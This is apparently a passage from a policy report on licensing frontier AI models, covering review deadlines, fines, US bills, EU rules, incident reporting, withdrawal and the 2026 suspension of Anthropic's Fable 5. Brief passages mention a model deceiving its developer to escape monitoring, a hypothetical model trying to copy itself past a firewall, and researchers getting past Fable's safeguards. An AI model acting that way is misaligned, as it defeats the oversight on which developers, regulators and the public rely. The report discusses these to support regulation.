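If AI models are approved automatically when a deadline passes, the regulator could easily lose its veto in practice. In the earlier example, the regulator has five teams, there are 40 releases a year and each test lasts six weeks. A model waits about six weeks on average for a free team. If the law allows 60 days in all and the test takes 42 of them, every model that waits more than 18 days will miss the deadline. More than half would wait that long, so more than 20 models a year would go on sale before their tests had finished. For those models, Larkfield and its competitors would only have to file an application and wait two months.

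With seven teams, hardly any models would miss the deadline. By the earlier estimates, the two extra teams would cost about $10 million a year. Opponents of licensing who couldn't repeal the law could therefore disable much of it by trimming the agency's budget. Developers could also overload the testers by all applying in the same month, or use up the review time by answering questions slowly. Regulators usually guard against slow answers by pausing the deadline while they wait for information.

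OpenAI's June 2026 proposal has a weaker version of this rule. In a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan notes that CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release, and that the developer could release the model if CAISI didn't finish on time. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

If a missed deadline meant automatic refusal, a regulator that gets blamed for accidents but not for delays could leave applications unanswered for months. A reasonable compromise is automatic permission for a limited release. If the regulator missed its deadline, Larkfield could offer Tern 4 to a few hundred vetted customers through its own service, but not to the public or as a download. Both the regulator and Larkfield would then have a reason to finish the review.

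### Conditions, appeals and penalties

A regulator with doubts about a model can often attach conditions to a licence instead of refusing it. It could allow Tern 4 only as a hosted service, which runs on Larkfield's servers or a cloud company's and which customers reach over the internet. It could also require an automatic misuse filter, a tested way to shut the model down, or limits on which tools customers may connect.

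Some licence conditions apply to the company rather than to a single model. The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023 (available from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office) would have granted licences on condition that developers maintained programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Withdrawing a company licence is a powerful threat because the developer could no longer offer any of its models. But it is so drastic that a regulator might never do it. Separate licences for each model would let the regulator punish smaller offences.

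Developers also need somewhere to appeal. Courts are good at deciding whether an agency followed the law, but few judges could say whether an experiment on pathogens was well designed. A panel of independent specialists could hear the technical arguments first, and the courts could then deal with points of law. The panel would have to be quick, because the best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If Larkfield won its case after a year, free open models would probably have overtaken the one it wanted to sell.

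An unreleased model would normally stay unreleased during an appeal. An emergency order against a model already in use should take effect at once, with a hearing a few days later, because wrongly delaying an order could lead to deaths, which is worse than the revenue Larkfield would lose from a mistaken one.

A fine deters a company only if breaking the law costs more than it earns. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day would come to $3.65 billion over a year, but a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If Tern 4 accounted for $30 million of that, Larkfield could pay the fine and keep $20 million a day. Lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the regulator's view of its next application would probably give the company stronger reasons to obey.

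Fines for secret violations have to be even larger, because some offenders escape detection. If using an unlicensed model internally is worth $500 million to a company and the chance of detection is one in five, the fine has to exceed $2.5 billion to make the violation unprofitable on average. Rewarding and legally protecting employees who report violations would raise the chance of detection, probably at less cost to the government than hiring more inspectors.

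### What governments can do now

No American federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The scheme in President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is voluntary and allows at most 30 days' access, 12 days too few for a six-week test. The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

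In practice the government has gone further. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 first as a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called this bad news and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

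This looks like a licence without the legal force or procedure. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but a company that needs the government's goodwill would be reluctant to. GPT-5.6 had no published standard to meet, and OpenAI had no deadline for an answer and no obvious place to appeal. A formal licence would set these rules, so it would restrict officials as well as developers. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, calls it a serious problem when the government acts against a developer without due process, using old powers designed for other purposes, and wants Congress to pass a law that fixes this.

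Members of Congress have proposed several versions of such a law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a 269-page text that also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

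Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the parts about frontier models and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. The July bill also requires developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted that the June draft, unlike state laws, left out such cases.

The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that test AI models, not the models themselves. Private "independent verification organisations" would assess the largest developers, and each would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organisation could show that it had found the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had ignored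 the advice. Verifiers would have a strong reason to be strict, because a single careless approval could put them out of business.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

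*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three new bills, stronger than earlier ones, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is the only one with a full licensing system. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies to examine models before the companies used them, even internally. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

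AI companies have published proposals too. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 relies mainly on public reports and outside evaluators. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing to place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training.

In the European Union, a developer doesn't need approval before releasing a general-purpose model. But under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for not complying.

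| Instrument | Scope | Listing duty | Test | Power to block | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with strong cyber skills | None | Classified, up to 30 days' access | None in the order | In force, voluntary |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission | By the developer, and the AI Office can run its own | After release only | In force |
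| FRONTIER Act, from the Great American AI Act draft | Large developers of frontier models | Register with a Commerce official | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Senate draft | AI companies | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Talks stalled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Unclear | Government testers inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft |
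| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Through applications | Independent verifiers | Yes, no release without approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| Anthropic's framework and Amodei's additions | Large developers | Public reports on major new models | Outside evaluators | Over risky training | Proposals |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what the FDA does, although private organisations would run the tests. The SAFE AI Act could have more effect on development. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other rules would not apply for 18 months. At the current pace, those rules would first apply to models at least a generation beyond the ones legislators had in mind.

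None of these bills is close to passing. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), presents the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states could strengthen. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

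### After approval

Once released, Tern 4 will have far more users than it had testers, and some will use it in ways that no tester tried. New software can also make an old model more capable, for example by letting it work through a long task in steps. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that the developer and the regulator repeat the tests from time to time with the best available tools.

Incident reports are the other main source of evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "critical safety incident" could be a theft of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Researchers also want developers to report near misses. If Tern 4 tries to copy itself to another computer and a firewall stops it, nobody gets hurt, but the regulator would want to know about it before approving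 Tern 5.

A regulator can't compare models by the number of incident reports alone. If Tern 4 had 40 reported incidents in 2 billion uses and a rival model had 10 in 100 million, the rival would have five times as many per use. The regulator therefore also needs usage figures. The developer of a hosted model has these, but for open-weight models they mostly don't exist.

Inspectors would visit Larkfield to check that it was running the approved weights with the approved safeguards. They should check most closely whether it was keeping promises that fall due after approval. Five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies for them. If Tern 4's licence required Larkfield to study misuse during the first year, that study might also go unfinished, because Larkfield's best staff would be working on the next model by the end of the year.

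One solution is to make the licence expire. Larkfield would get permission to sell for 12 months and would have to submit the study to continue. If it didn't, the permission would lapse, and the regulator wouldn't have to take a popular product off the market over missing paperwork. *Certified Safe* says regular renewal is unnecessary. That may be right for models that have met all their conditions, but a licence should have an end date if the studies it requires are unfinished.

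Larkfield will also want to change Tern 4. The FRONTIER Act would require a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a significant new feature, a new option for customers to fine-tune the model, or the release of its weights. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more exact criteria. Safety repairs need different treatment, because waiting for approval would leave the fault in place. If Larkfield finds a way past its safeguards, it should fix the problem immediately and tell the regulator afterwards. *Certified Safe* allows for this by letting the model stay in use while testers repeat a sample of the earlier experiments.

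### Withdrawing a model

If Larkfield runs Tern 4 as a hosted service, it can withdraw the model by switching it off, or restrict it by, for example, slowing it down, removing a tool or cutting off one group of customers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

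The technical part of withdrawing a licence is easier than managing the effect on customers. A hospital that has built its triage assistant on Tern 4 would lose the assistant in the middle of a shift. The FDA had the same problem with levothyroxine, the thyroid drug. A regulator could prepare by requiring developers to keep an older approved model ready as a replacement. Larkfield could then move its customers to Tern 3, so they would still have a model, though a less capable one. Aviation regulators face a similar difficulty, and they grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024 until inspectors had checked the aircraft, even though passengers missed flights.

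Nobody can withdraw published weights in this way. When a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide turned out to be poisonous in 1937, the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the 633 crates the maker had shipped. More than 100 people died, but the inspectors recovered 234 gallons, and every bottle they seized reduced the remaining supply. But anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can make more. If 40,000 people had downloaded Tern 4 and officials persuaded 99 per cent of them to delete it, 400 copies would remain, and any of their owners could post it again.

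A withdrawal order would still have some effect. Large hosting sites would remove the file, cloud companies could refuse to run it, and law-abiding businesses would switch to something else, so the number of users might fall sharply. But the people who ignored the order would include those the regulator was most worried about, and their copies would keep working without updates, monitoring or safeguards.

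Permission to publish weights is permanent in a way that other licences are not, so it should require stronger evidence. A regulator could first license Tern 4 as a hosted service for six months, collect incident reports and let outside researchers attack it before deciding whether to allow publication of the weights. During those months, Larkfield could still correct a mistake or switch the model off. Open-weight developers would lose much of their short commercial advantage during the delay, so it would make sense only for models that had come close to failing a test for dangerous abilities.

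## Whether a licence is the right instrument

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might require advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must be. The White House soon backed away. In July its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said "There will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Hassett's remark drew most of the standard arguments against licensing, which any official choosing between a licence and a lighter instrument will also hear.

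### What waiting costs

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer have opposed AI licensing since 2023. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, they argue that the FDA is too cautious because people blame it when an approved drug does harm, but not when patients die waiting for a good one. Their main example is beta blockers, now a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA approved the first of these drugs three years after Europe had it, and took years more to approve it for high blood pressure. They cite an estimate that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. They think delaying a frontier model could be worse because it might slow progress across the economy.

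Their figures are rough. They attribute tens of thousands of deaths per decade to all the FDA's delays combined, but the delay in approving beta blockers alone would account for that many, at a few thousand deaths a year. They also contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current, but most of a drug's development time is spent on discovery and trials rather than the FDA's review.

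The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments to American drug law. Drug innovation also fell in Britain, though by less, so the American law probably caused only part of the drop. But regulation can also prevent injuries like those from thalidomide, which harmed some 5,000 children in West Germany. At the same rate the United States, with more than three times the population, would have had perhaps 15,000 cases. It had 17 known cases because the FDA held the drug back, though few refusals prevent nearly as much harm.

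For a new regulator, the most useful study is Tomas Philipson and colleagues' 2008 analysis of faster drug approval after 1992, when the FDA began charging fees and hired more reviewers. They estimated that faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs the agency approved in those years and later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000. Slow reviews evidently cause loss of life, and an agency can avoid much of it by hiring enough reviewers. Rushing reviews is a poor substitute for hiring, since Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

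A patient who can't get a new drug may have no other treatment, but a customer waiting for Larkfield's Tern 4 can keep using Tern 3. In the earlier example, Tern 4 would bring $10 billion of benefits a year and could contribute to a $1 trillion disaster. If Tern 3 brings $8 billion a year, a six-week delay costs about $230 million in lost benefits, and the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 4,300. Nobody can measure a probability that small, but it seems easy for a review to achieve that reduction for a model that has given real help with a pathogen, and impossible for one that only writes advertisements.

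Security work is an exception, because a delay can leave defenders without a tool they need. Chilson and Thierer suggest giving them early access, which is compatible with a licence for general release.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to copy the FAA. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases, but also complains that drugs spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline. If an AI agency took even one year to review a model, the developer would often have replaced it before the review ended. A licence therefore makes sense only if the government pays for enough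 testers to finish in weeks.

### Rules that large firms can afford

On 30 November, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks thinks that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, especially if they have only one family of models to test, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

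The arithmetic supports him, because if the rules cost $5 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 per cent of it on complying, while one with $50 million would spend 10 per cent. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October Sacks had also attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, arguing that its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is probably right if compute is the only criterion, since more companies can afford a training run of that size each year.

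The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA rules had greatly reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies. Large companies were hurt much less, and they gained sales because they faced weaker competition. Small companies have since recovered, and many new drugs now start with them. But they often sell or license a promising drug to a larger firm that can pay for the last trials, which they can do because they own a patent. An AI start-up usually has no comparable patent to sell.

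Legislators can exempt small developers, as Anthropic's framework does with its revenue and spending limits. They can also have the government pay for the tests, which would cost about $650,000 per full test based on the earlier staffing figures. The FDA already waives its application fee, which is more than $4 million, for a small company's first drug.

An exemption also carries a risk, because people can strip the safeguards from smaller models too, as VandeHei and Allen note. It would be better to exempt small firms from fees and most paperwork than from the safety test, and to require the test only when a first screening shows a dangerous ability. Most of the custom models that concern Sacks would pass that screening and need nothing more.

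### Political punishment and free speech

Castro argues that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission to release a model. Earlier this year Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Castro asks readers to imagine the same dispute if the government could also have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases.

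Chilson and Thierer add that AI models produce speech. Requiring a licence for them might therefore be a prior restraint (a ban on speech before any court has found it unlawful), which American courts rarely permit. Thierer had a similar worry about the voluntary testing in the June executive order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes him on the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and on the risk that officials would gain influence over content.

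In response, Amodei proposes limiting the government's blocking power to the four risks that Anthropic wants developers to test, and adding protections against favouritism. A regulator can test whether Tern 4 helps people grow a pathogen without judging its politics. Narrow tests would also be easier to defend in court, but they may not be enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to license films only if the censor had the burden of proof and a court could rule promptly. If judges applied that standard to AI models, they could strike down a law that made developers prove their models safe, as drug companies must do for their drugs.

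Officials may be able to block a model even without a licensing law, as Anthropic found ten days after President Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory licensing.

### What happened to Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. In thousands of hours of testing, nobody found a universal "jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

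Amazon researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards. The government learned of it, and officials called Anthropic on 12 June. The two sides disagree about what followed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the calls said Anthropic brushed off the concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

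At 5.21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order under export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the order most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for work that may aid weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used this power to control chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

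Outsiders can't tell how serious the flaw was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method revealed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but all eight of the other models Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

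The Commerce Department allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests. The company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

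In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse voluntary tests. The description is fair, because for 19 days Anthropic needed official permission to offer its model to foreigners, with no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal except private negotiation. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable, which didn't protect the company, so the case doesn't show what happens to companies that refuse.

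Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The public record is not enough to tell whether they were right, largely because of the order's secrecy.

Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, yet concedes that such a formal process would provide due process, some predictability and oversight by Congress, all of which were missing in June. On the day it received the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. An official who rejects a licence because it could be abused should therefore compare it with the powers the government already has. A licensing law would improve on those powers only if it also stopped officials from using export controls to bypass it, except in emergencies that the law defines.

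### Ground lost to foreign developers

Castro warns that a licence would burden American firms while other countries kept building frontier models, and that anyone could download the open-weight ones. He compares this with encryption, where restricting mainstream American products would do little to keep the technology from determined criminals. Chinese models' large share of downloads and the short lag between the best closed and open models both support his argument.

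If that lag is four months, a six-week review would shorten an American company's time ahead on the market from about 17 weeks to 11. The company's research need not slow down, because its staff can work on the next model during the review. A government can also require a licence for foreign models sold in its territory, as the FDA does for foreign drugs. This would stop a hospital from buying an unlicensed Chinese model, though a criminal could still download it.

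Delaying a model's release by even a few months can be useful if defenders get access to it first, because they can find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get a model of similar ability. Castro wants governments to improve cybersecurity instead of holding models back, but the two policies work well together.

Amodei thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and would slow China by other means, such as chip controls. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. It wants an international agreement because the lead is much shorter than that. A national licence can provide time for work that takes months, such as patching software, but not the years that Lifland thinks are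 necessary to learn how to control superintelligent AI.

Foreign competition will also put pressure on the licensing agency. The Next Web reported that several outlets attributed the government's reversal on Fable partly to fear that foreign rivals would catch up, though officials did not give that explanation.

### A false sense of safety

A licence based on poor tests could do harm if it led people to trust a model more. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and colleagues doubted that governments had the technical and institutional means to make disclosure, registration, licensing or auditing work as their supporters hoped. The Fable dispute gives this view some support. The government helped test the model before its release and ordered restrictions three days afterwards, so either the tests had missed something serious or the order was a mistake.

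Good tests and a strong agency don't remove the problem. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and doctors prescribed it to millions of people before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors might have noticed the harm sooner if they had trusted the drug less.

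The best protection is a licence that lists exactly what testers checked. Tern 4's licence might state that the model passed cyber and biology tests in March 2027 with certain safeguards switched on, and that nobody has a reliable test for loss of control. A hospital would then know that the licence does not cover the quality of the model's medical advice.

The law should also leave developers open to lawsuits, so that Larkfield has a reason to look for dangers that the official tests don't cover. In 2008 the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over medical devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process, but in 2009 it let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug. Amodei prefers the second approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting regulation in addition to liability, with no protection for a company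 merely because it followed the rules.

### What each alternative needs from an inventory

The lighter instruments also depend on knowing what exists, but they need different lists.

| Instrument | What the inventory must contain | What it can do about a dangerous model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration alone | Covered models and a contact for each | Help officials find the developer | No duty to test |
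| Disclosure and audits | Large developers and their main models | Warn officials and the public | No power to stop a release |
| Liability with insurance | Who must be insured, and records that link harm to a model | Compensate victims, make risky conduct expensive | Developers can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Sector regulators | Uses in each sector, with the model behind each one | Stop or restrict a particular use | Nobody is responsible for the model as a whole |
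| Licensing developers | Every company above the threshold | Suspend the company or impose conditions on it | Misses people who alter models anonymously |
| Licensing models | Every covered model and each important new version | Refuse or limit its release | Needs good tests and a nearly complete list |

A government can require disclosure before it knows what to forbid. Amodei says Anthropic preferred disclosure in 2023 and 2024 because the exact form of the risks was unclear, and rules written too early might have imposed useless work and missed the real dangers. A regulator can add outside audits later. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that an Illinois law will soon make frontier developers hire independent auditors.

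Liability requires the least information in advance, because a court considers only the system that did the harm, but it requires a great deal afterwards. Someone who loses money because of a faulty hospital chatbot knows whom to sue, while someone harmed by an altered open-weight model may never find out which model it was. Compulsory insurance would require a list of the developers that must have a policy, much as governments keep registers of cars.

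Insurance also covers losses only up to a limit. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so even the company's entire value wouldn't cover a $1 trillion disaster. The United States has the same problem with nuclear power. Each plant's operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and the whole industry shares further costs up to a total of roughly $16 billion, after which the law leaves further compensation to Congress. An insurer asked to cover an AI catastrophe would also have to guess the premium, because it would lack the decades of accident records that nuclear insurers have.

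Sector regulators already have good lists of the organisations they supervise. A banking regulator knows the banks and can ask each of them which AI systems decide on loans and which models those systems use. But if a flaw in Tern 4 affects banks, hospitals and airlines, three agencies may have to discover it separately. A shared register number would let one agency warn the others. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that relying on laws written for other industries builds up "regulatory debt", quick fixes that make later regulation harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

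Licensing developers instead of models would make the list much shorter. The usual precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that oversees American firms trading securities for customers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI version in the summer of 2026. Such a body could inspect a company's security and its internal use of models without deciding whether every update counts as a new model. But Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also quote the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. An AI body without a law and a supervising agency would probably be weaker.

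### When to choose which

A government that doesn't know who develops or uses the AI systems in its country should start with registration. It costs little, and officials can drop it if the information turns out to be useless. If officials already know the main developers but can't yet say which test a model should pass, they will learn more from disclosure and audits than from a list of names.

Liability with insurance suits harms that are common, limited in size and easy to trace, such as a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong price. Where the danger comes mainly from how a system is used, as with software that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, the existing sector regulator is usually the best choice because it understands the work.

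Some dangers arise before a developer releases a model. If the main worry is the theft of weights or the developer's internal use of a powerful model, a government should license the developer and inspect its security. This works best while only a few companies can train such models.

A licence for each model is justified when a mistake could be disastrous and hard to reverse, a test can detect the danger reasonably well, and the agency has enough staff to decide within weeks. It also requires courts that can overrule the agency quickly. In a country where officials punish companies they dislike and the courts can't stop them, a licence would give those officials another way to do so, and disclosure with strong liability would be safer. The choice is harder in the United States, because officials there have already stopped a model without a licensing law.
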